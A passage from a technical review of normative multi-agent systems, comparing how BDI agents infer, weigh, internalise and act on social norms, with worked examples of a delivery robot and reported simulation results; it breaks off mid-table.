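| Walker crosses and someone objects | 0.025 | 0.004 | × 6.25 |
| Walker crosses and nobody objects | 0.025 | 0.396 | ÷ 15.8 |

On these figures, one crossing with a rebuke is about as much evidence for the norm as four walkers who keep to the path. A crossing that r7 watches to the end without hearing an objection cancels out the evidence from six such walkers.

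The result depends heavily on the 40%. If the grass were muddy and only 10% would cross it even without a norm, ten walkers on the path would multiply the odds by 1.7 instead of 99, and r7 would still think the norm very unlikely. The calculation also assumes that the walkers decide independently. If the ten were a tour group following a guide, r7 would have seen something closer to one decision than ten.

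Cranefield and colleagues built a full method on this principle. They represent the world as a network of points, and their candidate norms are rules about movement, such as "never visit n", "eventually visit n" or "after c, go next to n". The observer updates the odds of each candidate relative to the hypothesis that there are no norms, using one ratio for the route an agent took and another for any sanctions along the way.

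The ratio for the route comes from the plans that could have produced it. If agents comply with probability c, the chance of seeing a route under a given norm is

c × (share of compliant plans that contain the route) + (1 − c) × (share of all plans that contain it)

Suppose four equally popular routes lead from the lobby door to the lift, only one of them passes the front desk, and c is 0.99. Under a norm to visit the desk, a visitor takes that route with probability 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.25, or about 0.99. Without the norm the probability is 0.25, so each visitor who passes the desk multiplies the odds that the norm exists by almost 4. If all four routes passed the desk, the ratio would be 1 and the visitors would provide no evidence. The observer therefore avoids one of the mistakes of plan recognition, inferring an obligation from something people cannot avoid doing. The observer can also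 give more weight to easier or more popular plans, although the experiments treat all plans as equally likely.

The sanctions ratio adjusts the odds of a candidate norm according to whether punishment follows a step that would break it. In the experiments, other agents notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice, while any step has a 1% chance of being punished for some other reason. With these settings, a punishment right after a step that would break the norm multiplies its odds by 98, and the absence of one divides them by about 50. Few real societies punish violations this reliably, so sanctions are unusually informative in the experiments.

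The test network had 35 points and seven norms. Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with norm mining, as Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and colleagues had developed it, and with the second version of plan recognition. They judged each by the plans an observer would go on to choose. Precision is the percentage of its plans that comply with the real norms. Recall is the percentage of compliant plans that it allows itself to use. After 20 observations, the average results were:

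| How often the observed agents disregarded the norms | Bayesian precision / recall | Mining precision / recall | Plan recognition precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Bayesian observer does much better than the other methods. In the last row, the observed agents chose their plans as if there were no norms, so the observer must have learned almost entirely from the punishments. The other methods inferred so many false norms that they ruled out nearly every legitimate plan. Cranefield and colleagues concede that they wrote the test norms in their own notation, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. If they implemented the tally as printed, its flaw would also help to explain the zeros for plan recognition.

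The best results are less impressive on their own. With 1% violations, precision rose only from 63% after one observation to 65% after twenty, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. So watching more agents mainly helped the observer identify unnecessary restrictions. Over a third of its plans still broke a real norm, even though it was deliberately cautious by acting on the 18 or so most likely norms, more than twice the actual number.

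### Assuming that everyone else knows the rules

In the lawn example, somebody had to supply the 40% and the 5%. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, have the observer calculate such figures by planning on the other agents' behalf. (Tan is the same researcher who asked people about trays.)

The observer assumes that other agents pursue their own interests within a set of norms that they all share. For each candidate norm, it works out how good each available action would be for another agent if that norm were in force. This value, written Q, is the total reward the agent could expect after taking the action, minus the costs of breaking the norm. The observer then assumes that agents usually but not always choose the better actions:

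P(action) is proportional to exp(Q)

If 40% of walkers cross the grass when no norm forbids it, crossing must be worth about 0.4 less to them than taking the path. A norm that lowers the value of crossing by another 2.5 would reduce that share to 5%. The observer multiplies its belief in each possibility by the probability of the observed behaviour under that possibility, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

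A candidate prohibition consists of an action and a forbidden effect, such as moving onto a square with apples in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a time limit. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps.

The experiments simulate an orchard where agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow up to five norms about harvesting, property, cleaning and paying the cleaner. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps and considers 68 possible rules. All the agents, including the newcomer, are designed to prefer complying with norms, and no agent punishes another.

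With all five norms in force, the newcomer had acquired 83% of them by the end, meaning it believed each with a probability of at least 0.95. Oldenburg and Tan contrast its 300 steps with the millions that trial-and-error learning needs. Its confidence in the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner averaged only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to hand over the apples and often failed, which the newcomer mistook for a sign that the duty did not exist.

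Its precision fell as it watched for longer, from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end. By then, it had accepted about two norms that nobody held for every one it got right. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, precision ended at 6%.

Some of the false rules came from the environment. The cleaner kept the river from ever getting more than 55% polluted, so the newcomer never saw anyone move above that level and concluded that nobody may move when pollution is higher than that. Other false rules overlapped with true ones. If the real trigger for cleaning is 30% pollution, much of the same behaviour also fits a trigger of 40%. A learner that compared whole sets of rules could tell that one rule makes the other unnecessary, but there are far too many sets to compare. The newcomer therefore scores each rule separately, as if it were the only norm, and the same behaviour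 counts as evidence for both. Cranefield and colleagues also score norms one at a time.

The harm done by the extra rules depends on what they forbid. A false rule that makes an agent stand still beside a filthy river does little harm if the river is never filthy. But a visitor to r7's building that had learned two false rules for every real one could be very slow to deliver a parcel.

Assuming that everyone else already knows the norms makes the problem manageable, because the observer doesn't have to guess what each agent believes. The assumption is reasonable when one newcomer joins three experienced agents, but it fails when most of the population is new. An agent that crosses the lawn because it doesn't know the norm against doing so then counts as much against that norm as one that crosses knowingly.

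Oldenburg and Tan tested this by letting agents die and replacing them with novices. A prohibition against eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. A novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn its duties from. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through and gave novices less to learn from.

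In another run, three learners started with no norms. They came to agree on some because each tried out possible rules and the others mistook this for compliance. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. The agents did now have norms, although they had begun by inferring ones that did not exist.

### From an inferred rule to a goal

To act on an inferred norm, a BDI agent has to store it as a belief and then derive a goal from it. After EMIL-A recognises a norm, its adoption module may turn the normative belief into a normative goal if the agent believes that doing what others want will help it achieve something it already wants. The compliance module then acts on the goal unless the agent has already achieved it or has more important goals that conflict with it. Cecconi and colleagues describe these modules but implement only the recogniser. A later version of EMIL-A can also internalise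 norms.

In Jason, a programmer could connect the two steps with one plan. Suppose r7 has watched the lobby and stored the belief inferred(sign_in, on_entry, 0.96), where the last number is the probability that the norm exists. The plan might read

+inside(B) : inferred(sign_in, on_entry, P) & P >= 0.95 <- !sign_in(B).

When r7 enters a building, the plan checks whether r7's belief in the norm is strong enough. If it is, r7 adopts the goal of signing in and uses its ordinary plan for the desk terminal to do so.

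The programmer had to know about signing in to write this line. A general version would have to turn any inferred rule into a goal, much as N-Jason does with the obligations it receives. But inferred rules lack some of the information that N-Jason and n-BDI rely on. Cranefield and colleagues' observer might learn "eventually visit the desk", which gives the type of norm and the required state, but no role, deadline or end. The rule also includes no sanction, because the observer treats every punishment as the same signal and can't distinguish a frown from a fine. Oldenburg and Tan's rules do include roles and time limits, but their agents comply because the designer has given them a penalty for violating norms, regardless of how other agents would respond to a violation.

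The probability is also unsuitable as a salience in n-BDI, because salience represents how important a norm is. For example, r7 may be 99% sure that people here hold doors for one another and only 60% sure that they evacuate when a bell rings. If a designer used these probabilities in place of the experts' saliences, r7 would form a stronger desire to hold doors than to evacuate, other things being equal.

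Finally, the agent has to be able to revise its belief in a norm. On the lawn, r7 must see 17 walkers in a row keep to the path before it is at least 95% sure of the norm. If it then sees someone cross the lawn but doesn't see what happens afterwards, its confidence falls to about 76%. The Jason plan above checks the probability only once, so if r7 had already set off round the lawn, it would continue with a goal it no longer had sufficient reason for. A second plan could drop the goal when the belief weakens, but r7 might then keep changing direction as people walked by. Winikoff and colleagues' agent doesn't have this problem, because its designer is certain about the norms.

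### What the observer has to know already

These methods can find a rule only if it is among the candidates. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer has a list of 68 candidates, and Cranefield and colleagues' observer has every rule that its small language can express. If the true norm is "keep off the grass except on Sundays" and the list has only "keep off the grass", r7 will see many apparent violations every Sunday. A richer language could express the exception, but the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of conditions a rule may have.

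An observer can search the candidate norms without scoring them all. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly between candidates and spends most of its time on those that best fit the evidence. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could provide a list of plausible norms for the observer to start from.

Alcaraz (2026) studies exceptions to norms in the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Alcaraz's agent has an adviser that argues about whether a norm applies in the current context, and designers often have to write those arguments by hand. Alcaraz reviews methods for mining norms and adds an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data. The algorithm looks for reasons that suspend a norm and for further reasons that restore it. For example, an ambulance crew may skip the front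 desk, unless they have only come to deliver a letter. Alcaraz compares the algorithm's accuracy with that of a standard classifier on several datasets. The datasets are tables of cases, so an agent in a lobby would first have to turn what it sees into such a table.

Other recent work tests whether an agent can discover hidden rules by acting. *NormGym* (2026), a test of normative competence in social interaction, lists RULEARN and AutumnBench from 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 from 2026. A player cannot break the hidden rules of a puzzle, so an agent that is good at discovering how a world works may still fail to notice that it should not do something it is able to do. *NormGym* also describes inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers hidden constraints from demonstrations by experts who respect them. This is close to Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method, which also assumes that nobody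 misbehaves.

Most of these methods also assume that the observer sees everything relevant. Oldenburg and Tan's agents see the complete state of the orchard and every action in it. Cranefield and colleagues let the observer see only part of an agent's journey, as long as that part has no gaps. Oren and Meneguzzi need whole journeys and leave partial ones to future work. r7 would see the lobby from one corner, and could easily miss that a visitor had signed in online the day before.

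An agent that assumes norms stay the same will go on obeying a norm after it has been abolished, even if it sees everything perfectly. The more it observed beforehand, the longer this lasts. Suppose r7 has watched 100 walkers under the norm, of whom 95 kept to the path, and the park then abolishes the norm, after which 40% of people cross. If r7 ignores rebukes, it will need to see about 50 more walkers before its odds that the norm exists are back to even. If it had watched 1,000 walkers beforehand, it would need to see almost 600 more.

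A designer can reduce this delay by making old observations count for less, but the agent will then be less certain about norms that have not changed. Norm miners already do something similar. The agent in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* keeps checking whether sanctions still follow, so it can modify or remove a norm it has found. But sanctions may stop either because the norm has gone or because everyone now obeys it, and the agent cannot tell which from a record of sanctions alone.

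## Should an agent weigh a norm each time or follow it without weighing?

Once an agent knows a norm, it can follow it without weighing it, or it can compare the consequences of obeying and disobeying each time the norm applies. For example, r7 could sign in at the front desk without considering the alternative, or it could weigh the front-desk rule in every lobby.

Those who favour weighing argue that a fixed rule will fail in some case that nobody foresaw. Meneguzzi and colleagues imagine drones, ships and other unmanned vehicles working together after a natural disaster. Norms set the drones' permitted altitudes and the way a ship should turn to avoid a collision. They argue that a vehicle that finds a critically ill survivor should be able to break a norm to carry out the rescue.

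The objection to weighing a norm each time is that the agent obeys only when its desires favour obeying. In Winikoff and colleagues' example, a train passenger's attitude to public goods decides whether it buys a ticket. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, add that agents that calculate whether to comply do so only while punishment is likely, so society has to keep devoting resources to enforcement. The agents also spend effort repeating the same calculation.

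### The fire-rescue simulation

Criado and colleagues tested the case for weighing by simulating their fireman and its norm about risky rescues. The building is a square grid, 3 to 10 squares wide, with one door. Victims wait at random positions, and the fireman searches for them and carries them to the door. One square is on fire at the start, and another catches fire at every step. If the flames cut off every path to the door, the fireman dies.

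One version of the fireman has no norms and continues until it has rescued everyone it can reach or dies. Another applies the norm as a fixed threshold, heading for the door if the share of surrounding squares on fire exceeds 0.31. The n-BDI fireman compares the prospects of leaving and staying, and obeys the norm if its willingness exceeds 0.08. It comes in three personalities. The empathetic fireman desires its own survival and the victims' survival equally, both with degree 1. The coward's desire to save victims is only 0.5, as is the brave fireman's desire to save itself.

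Criado and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trying a range of values, with 1,000 runs for each, and keeping the most successful. They then ran each fireman 1,000 times for every combination of grid size, door size and number of victims. Success is the percentage of victims saved multiplied by the percentage of runs in which the fireman survives. For victims saved, 100% is the average number that a fireman without norms saves.

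| Fireman | Victims saved (%) | Fireman survives (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 99.96 | 22.49 | 22.48 |
| Fixed threshold | 80.95 | 79.16 | 63.14 |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 87.83 | 76.80 | 66.76 |
| Coward n-BDI | 84.22 | 79.80 | 66.17 |
| Brave n-BDI | 99.87 | 36.46 | 36.41 |

Having the norm at all makes the biggest difference, since even the crude threshold almost triples success. Weighing adds much less, with Criado and colleagues reporting that the empathetic fireman improves on the fixed threshold by 5.73%, a relative gain equal to 3.62 percentage points. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. Part of it comes from trading survival for rescues, as the empathetic fireman saves more victims but dies more often. The coward is better evidence for weighing, because it saves more victims than the fixed-threshold fireman and survives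 about as often.

The n-BDI firemen also use more information than the fixed-threshold fireman, because they consider their distance from the door and from any victims nearby. A fixed rule could use distances too, for example by telling the fireman to leave if there is fire beside it and no victim within three squares. Criado and colleagues did not try such a rule, so the 3.62 points may come from the extra information and not from the weighing.

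Risk affects only the strength of the n-BDI fireman's desire to leave, so one burning square next to it has the same effect as five, unless the simulator uses that strength in a way the paper doesn't describe. The fireman estimates a lower chance of getting out the farther it is from the door, and the calculation has no term for its chance of surviving if it stays. It is therefore less willing to leave the deeper it is inside the building, where the fire is most likely to trap it.

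The simulation is also a weak test of how the firemen cope with unforeseen conditions, because Criado and colleagues tuned both thresholds on the same kinds of grid used for the comparison. They could have tuned the thresholds on small buildings and then sent the firemen into large ones, or made the fire spread faster. The fixed-threshold fireman's results do vary more than those of the others, which fits the researchers' view that it adapts less well. They expect a larger gain with several firemen, but they simulated only one, with a single norm, so they could not test what happens when norms conflict or when other agents are weighing norms too.

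### The effect of the agent's desires

The fireman's desires matter far more than whether it weighs the norm. Success among the n-BDI firemen ranges from 36.41% to 66.76%, a gap of about 30 points. Applying their formula to a fireman standing at the door, certain to survive if it leaves, shows how differently they behave once the norm applies. The coward always leaves. The empathetic fireman leaves unless it has at least a 72% chance of saving another victim, and the brave one stays for anything above about 20%. (The paper prints the formula slightly differently for this experiment, which changes these percentages but not their order.)

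Criado and colleagues tuned the threshold of 0.08 for the empathetic fireman and reused it for the other two firemen, which may have put the brave one at a disadvantage. But even with a threshold of zero, the brave fireman at the door would stay if he had a one-in-three chance of saving someone.

The brave fireman saves almost every victim, which is what it most wants. It scores badly because the measure of success gives its own life more weight than it does, so it would be unfair to call it a failure. Criado and colleagues see the range of personalities as an advantage, since a designer can choose the one that suits the job.

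That helps only the agent's designer. In an open environment, the fire service would issue the norm and other people would build the firemen. The service presumably wants the norm to keep firemen alive, yet the brave ones accept it, weigh it and still die in 64% of rescues. Although Criado and colleagues offer this experiment in favour of weighing, it shows the objection to weighing most plainly.

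### How ν-BDI chooses which norms to break

In n-BDI, a norm influences the agent by creating a desire, while in ν-BDI it applies to the agent's plans. Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues explain in *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans* that programmers write plans to achieve an agent's own goals and cannot allow for every restriction in the societies where the agent may work. Some earlier designs handled a prohibition by removing the offending plan from the library, which is often more than the norm requires. If one area is unsafe, for example, a rescue agent should stop sending people there but can still evacuate them elsewhere.

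Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, therefore attach norms to single steps of a plan, as limits on the values the step can take. Suppose a plan for floods contains the step evacuate(X, Y), which moves people from area X to area Y, and a norm forbids evacuating anyone to an unsafe area. If areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, the agent adds this note to the step:

Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6

For an obligation, the agent copies the limits unchanged. If it must reroute traffic from area 2 through one of the next three areas, the step reroute(2, Z) gets the note 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5. The agent collects the notes from all the steps, so it can check a plan against them before starting. It compares steps with norms 20,000 times to annotate a library of 100 plans with 10 steps each when 20 norms are in force.

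The rule for prohibitions seems to contain a mistake. It reverses each limit in the norm separately but still requires all the reversed limits to hold. If r7 must stay off floors 3 to 5, the rule turns the forbidden range, "at least 3 and at most 5", into "below 3 and above 5". No floor meets both conditions, so r7 would conclude that it may not go anywhere. The "and" should become an "or".

An agent that accepts only plans that pass the check can never break a norm, even when it has no other way to reach its goal. Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore have the agent rank its plans by utility. In the later and fuller version of ν-BDI, the formula is

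utility = value of the plan + (norms fulfilled × w₁) − (norms broken × w₂)

where the designer sets the weights w₁ and w₂. To count the norms, the agent simulates each option step by step, since a plan can bring a norm into force while it is running.

In Meneguzzi and colleagues' example, area 1 is flooding. The agent has to isolate it, evacuate people to another area and send in an emergency crew from a third area with a higher number than the second. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the crew to come from nearby, which here means areas 2 to 4. Nothing marks area 2 as unsafe at the start, but isolating area 1 makes it so. An agent that looked only at the norms in force when it chose the plan would miss this. With both weights at 1 and no difference in value between the options, the scores are:

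| People go to | Crew comes from | Evacuation norm | Crew norm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| area 2 | area 3 | broken | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 4 | broken | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 5 | broken | broken | −2 |
| area 3 | area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| area 3 | area 5 | fulfilled | broken | 0 |
| area 4 | area 5 | fulfilled | broken | 0 |

The agent sends people to area 3 and brings the crew from area 4. If that option were not available, it would face a four-way tie. Two of the tied options move people into danger, and the other two bring the crew from slightly too far away. The formula scores them equally because it counts norms without weighting them by importance. A designer could give each norm its own weight, but she would need a source for the weights, such as the experts who supply the saliences in n-BDI. Meneguzzi and colleagues warn that designers would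 find it hard to choose the numbers for belief, salience and relevance in Criado's design, and that the combined effect of these numbers may be unpredictable.

The designer can also use the settings to decide whether the agent weighs norms at all. Suppose the three plans that evacuate people to area 2 have a value of 3 because they are quicker, and the other plans have a value of zero. The first two options in the table then score 3, and the agent breaks the evacuation norm. But if the designer sets the value of every plan and the reward for fulfilling norms to zero, any plan that breaks a norm scores below zero. The agent can then reject a plan as soon as it finds a violation in the simulation, and it behaves like a rule follower whenever it has a compliant plan.

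There is less evidence for ν-BDI than for n-BDI. *Nu-BDI* contains no experiment. The later paper mentions empirical testing and claims that the computation required stays within reasonable bounds, but gives no figures and leaves a detailed analysis to future work. The agent also assumes that all its actions succeed, so it weighs each plan by a single predicted outcome. If the road to area 3 floods during the evacuation, the plan with the best score could turn out to be the worst.

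### Norms that an agent stops weighing

Most drivers stop at a red light without first estimating the fine. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte built an agent, EMIL-I-A, that can acquire this kind of habit. It extends EMIL-A, whose norm recogniser detects words like "must", by adding a module for internalising norms. An agent that has internalised a norm complies with it regardless of reward or punishment.

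At first, an EMIL-I-A agent estimates the chance of punishment from how many of the violations it sees go unpunished, and it complies if the chance is above 30%. It stops calculating once the norm's salience is above a threshold and it has done the calculation more than a set number of times, always with the same result. For example, a driver who has weighed the fine at a hundred red lights and stopped at every one has little to gain from weighing it again.

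The agent continues to update the norm's salience after that. Andrighetto and colleagues give each kind of evidence a weight:

| What the agent does or sees | Effect on salience |
|---|---|
| It complies itself | +0.99 |
| It breaks the norm itself | −0.99 |
| Another agent complies | +0.33 |
| Another agent breaks the norm and escapes punishment | −0.66 |
| An agent that complies punishes a violator without comment | +0.33 |
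| An agent that complies punishes a violator and states the norm | +0.99 |

The agent adds these up, scales the total and combines it with the salience so far. If salience drops too low, the agent goes back to calculating.

Andrighetto and colleagues tested the design on 100 agents that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The norm is to cooperate. After each game, a player can give up 1 unit to take 4 units from an opponent who defected. Ten agents are educators, which send out messages about the norm. The others are a mix of internalisers and "strategic" agents, which know of no norms and learn by trial and error what earns them the most.

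In one experiment, punishment is possible only until step 600, which is about how long the internalisers take to internalise the norm. Cooperation remains stable after that only if there are many internalisers. The pattern is similar when punishment gradually becomes less likely. Populations with more internalisers also punish less, so both punishers and those they punish lose less. Andrighetto and colleagues present most of these results as graphs, averaged over 25 runs, and don't quantify the effect.

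The weights in the table help to explain the pattern. Suppose all punishment and messages have stopped, and an internaliser that still cooperates sees 65 of the other 99 agents cooperate and 34 defect. The total is

0.99 + (65 × 0.33) − (34 × 0.66) = 0

If there are any more defectors, salience falls, and the internalisers eventually start calculating again, notice that nobody is punishing anyone, and defect too. With these weights, the norm can outlast punishment only if about two-thirds of the population keep following it. The educators' messages would lower that figure somewhat.

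These experiments are weaker evidence against weighing than they seem. The internalisers take the place of strategic agents, so a population with more internalisers also has fewer agents that ignore the norm. A fairer comparison would replace the internalisers with agents that know the norm but never stop calculating. Andrighetto and colleagues test such agents in a further experiment, alongside ten internalisers, and find that the calculating agents defect once they think the chance of punishment is below 30%. But this follows from the threshold that the researchers gave them. The timing may also have helped the internalisers, since punishment disappears at about the time they stop needing it. If it had disappeared at step 300, the internalisers might have started defecting at once.

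Unlike the n-BDI fireman, the calculating agents in these experiments have only the sanction as a reason to comply. *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* suggests another motive.

A 2022 proposal gives agents simulated emotions, so that breaking a norm produces guilt or shame. An agent that anticipated guilt could weigh it as a reason to comply, even when nobody was watching. But its current mood would also affect whether it complied, making its behaviour harder to predict.

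Villatoro's *Self-policing through norm internalization* challenges the case for weighing more directly. In a simulated market where services and tasks keep changing, internalisers adapted better and cooperated more than agents that only calculate utility, even though adaptability is supposed to be the main advantage of weighing. But the calculating agents in this study, too, were purely self-interested, so it doesn't show how internalisers would compare with agents that weigh norms as n-BDI agents do.

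Other work on internalisation offers little to compare with these simulations. In *Normative rational agents*, Tufiş and Ganascia extend the BDI loop with steps for internalising norms and resolving conflicts between them. They find an evaluation "fairly difficult to imagine" and illustrate the design with a science fiction scenario.

### How an internalised norm differs from a built-in one

Ordinarily, an agent that has internalised a norm follows it without weighing it, just like an agent whose designer built the norm in. But the first agent acquired the habit through experience and can lose it the same way, whereas a built-in norm stays until the designer removes it.

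In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the internalisers know the norm from the start, so they acquire only the habit of not calculating. This falls short of Andrighetto and colleagues' own definition of internalisation, a process that turns a norm into a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. They criticise Joshua Epstein for treating internalisation as learning not to think about norms, because that would make a sense of duty no different from a habit. Yet their module does roughly what Epstein describes, by switching off the calculation when its result has become predictable. It adds a way to switch the calculation back on.

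An internaliser's ability to reconsider a norm is useful when the norm has outlived its purpose, but it works only if somebody breaks the norm. If every agent were an internaliser, they would all comply, the norm's salience would stay high, and none would ever reconsider. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that a society needs some strategic or calculating agents as well.

The same mechanism can make an agent lose a good norm. Suppose r7 has internalised the front-desk rule, and a company then fills the building with robots that never sign in. If the guard does nothing, r7's habit will weaken, and r7 may eventually stop signing in too. If the rule were built in, r7 would keep signing in however many robots ignored the rule.

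Internalisation also doesn't help with exceptions. Salience changes gradually as observations add up, so an agent can use it to detect that a norm is fading, but not that an ambulance is stuck behind it at a red light. Andrighetto and colleagues point out that a human driver stops responding automatically in such a case. Their agent has no equivalent mechanism, and they leave conflicts between norms to future work. A ν-BDI agent with norms about red lights and ambulances could compare waiting with moving on.

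A designer could combine the two approaches by having the agent follow norms out of habit and weigh them only in unusual situations. The agent would then need a way to recognise those situations. If the designer supplied a list of exceptions, the agent would still follow the norm out of habit in any case the list left out, which is the problem that weighing was meant to solve.

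## Can an agent carry out a norm its designer did not foresee?

Once r7 knows the front-desk rule and has decided to follow it, it still needs a way to do so. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains that an AgentSpeak(L) agent considers a plan for a goal only while it holds that goal. If none of r7's plans has signing in as its goal, r7 can know the norm, believe it applies and want to comply, but still go straight to the lift.

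Prohibitions cause a different problem. Suppose the building's managers forbid robots to block the fire doors. r7 doesn't need a new plan to comply, but it has to identify which of its existing plans would leave it parked in front of a fire door, and a plan's list of actions doesn't include their effects.

### Editing the plan library

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck (2009), in *Norm-Based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents*, let the agent change its plan library while it is running. When the agent accepts an obligation, it adds a plan for complying. When it accepts a prohibition, it suppresses the plans that would break it. For the front-desk rule, the added plan could be as short as

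+inside(B) <- !signIn(B).

r7 can write this line by copying from the norm. The condition that activates the norm becomes the trigger, and the required act becomes a goal. But that goal needs a plan of its own. If r7 already has one for the desk terminal, the new line connects it to the norm. If not, a planner might still combine "drive to the desk" with "send the code", provided somebody has told r7 what each action achieves.

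Now suppose the managers close the lift to robots. r7 searches its plans for the action of taking the lift, suppresses the delivery plan that contains it and uses the ramp instead. The search must also follow subgoals. If r7 has a single delivery plan that merely sets the goal of reaching the third floor, and separate plans for that goal use the lift and the ramp, r7 should suppress only the lift plan, because it couldn't deliver anything without the delivery plan.

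Lee and colleagues point out that Meneguzzi and Luck take no account of deadlines or sanctions and assume that norms never conflict. The agent also can't knowingly break a norm it has accepted. Alcaraz notes that to allow violations, a designer would need to add a process for accepting or rejecting norms.

The added plan also has a timing problem. When r7 enters the building, it forms an intention to sign in but keeps its intention to deliver the parcel, and nothing determines which it acts on first. It could reach the third floor before it visits the desk.

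### Checking each action

*Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem with a rescue robot. The robot's program takes it from room to room, and a norm at the current disaster site requires it to tell the other robots about each room it has searched before moving to the next. If the robot is given a goal to send the message, it may not send the message in time. A new rule for sending the message would compete with the existing rule for leaving the room. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore leave the agent's program unchanged and add a layer that checks each action just before the agent performs it.

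They write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "before" to ordinary logic. In this notation the front-desk rule would be

always (φ → (signIn before takeLift))

where φ stands for "r7 is in the lobby and has not signed in". A standard translation turns the formula into four simple rules, with the help of a marker w, which means that r7 is still waiting to sign in:

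φ → not takeLift

φ → (w or signIn)

w → next (not takeLift)

w → next (w or signIn)

When r7 enters the lobby, φ becomes true. Because r7 has not signed in, w must also be true, so r7 can't take the lift next. It must either sign in or keep waiting. Once it signs in, w no longer has to be true, and r7 can take the lift.

The words "has not signed in" are necessary. The rescue norm in the paper has no such condition, so a robot that sent its message and then stopped to pick up a tool would have to send the message again before leaving, because it would still be in a searched room.

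The layer lets the agent carry out the action it has chosen if the norms allow it. The layer can also trigger an action named in the rules, such as signing in, even if the agent would never have chosen it. When both are possible, the agent needs a strategy. A lazy agent puts off its duties until the last moment, and may then have to do two things at once or find that the desk has closed. A greedy agent performs them immediately, but the norms may then block something it could have done if it had waited.

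Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that such an agent never takes a step that breaks its norms. The proof is easy because the agent stops if every possible step would break one. They call this property weak compliance and concede that an agent that never acted would also have it. But they also show that their agent, unlike an inactive one, behaves exactly as before when it has no norms.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2015) count stopping as a violation. They imagine a care robot that must leave the patient's room as soon as the family enters, and must hold a device as soon as the doctor asks. If both happen at once, a robot that stops violates both norms. They define an agent as strongly compliant if every step of every possible run satisfies the norms, and prove that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when no run reaches a conflict. A conflict arises when every way of satisfying the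 norms would involve an action the agent can't perform, an action the norms also forbid, or two actions at the same time.

Some sets of norms make conflict unavoidable, but norms that only forbid actions are safe for any agent, because it can always wait. Norms that require one action before another, like the front-desk rule, are safe for the same reason. r7 can therefore always comply with that rule, although it could do so by waiting in the lobby forever.

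The mechanism doesn't steer r7 away from that. In the 2015 version, when the norms rule out everything the agent would have chosen, it may take any action they allow, so r7 could sign in, wait or drive back into the street. The layer looks only one step ahead, which reduces computation but means it can't identify signing in as the action that would get the parcel upstairs.

### Wording, states and forbidden conditions

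N-Jason works with whole plans, and acts on an unforeseen obligation if the obligation's wording matches the goal of a plan. The match depends only on form, so a plan for signIn(B) matches signIn(b1) but not register(b1), even if the plan would do exactly what the desk requires. It wouldn't match signIn(r7, b1) either, because that adds the robot's name. Lee and colleagues concede that their agent will ignore or violate norms that match one of its plans in meaning but use different terms.

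They also distinguish norms about events from norms about states. An event norm requires an act, such as sending a code before a timeout, and the agent may well have a plan for that act. A state norm requires a condition to hold, often one that combines several institutional facts. For example, every visitor on the third floor might need to have signed in and to have a host. r7 would have to work out which parts of this condition are false, which of those it can change, and in what order to change them. N-Jason leaves state norms to future work. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also consider only actions, because reaching a state may take several actions, and other norms may constrain each one.

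The distinction is less clear in practice. The pub robot's obligation to be at the exit describes a state, and the robot can fulfil it only because its programmer happened to name the movement plan after its destination.

Norms that forbid a state are even harder to obey, because BDI platforms don't predict what state a plan would bring about. As a practical solution, Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state. Instead of "don't be on the train without a ticket", the agent gets "if you have no ticket, don't board". They grant that the two norms are not equivalent. For example, a passenger whose ticket expires mid-journey breaks the original norm but not the substitute.

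Proper look-ahead needs a description of what every action does. NoA's programmers supply the effects of each plan, and ν-BDI simulates plans before choosing one. Winikoff and colleagues consider using such descriptions to find where in a program a norm might apply, but aren't sure the benefit would justify the extra work for the programmer.

Their own method can't yet take in a new norm at run time. Jason lets a running agent add the plans it would need, but it would be harder to replace the designer's judgement about where to link the norm and how to rate the new options.

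### One new norm, four robots

Suppose a building starts requiring visitors to sign in, and four versions of r7 arrive. Each has a plan, left over from another client, that sends the robot's code to the desk terminal. The plan's goal is signIn(B), which does not appear in any delivery plan. The next day the managers replace "sign in" with "register" in all their messages and change nothing else.

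| Design | "Visitors must sign in" | "Visitors must register" |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in norms | cannot take in the norm | cannot take in the norm |
| n-BDI | signs in, if it expects obeying to turn out better | wants to register but finds no plan |
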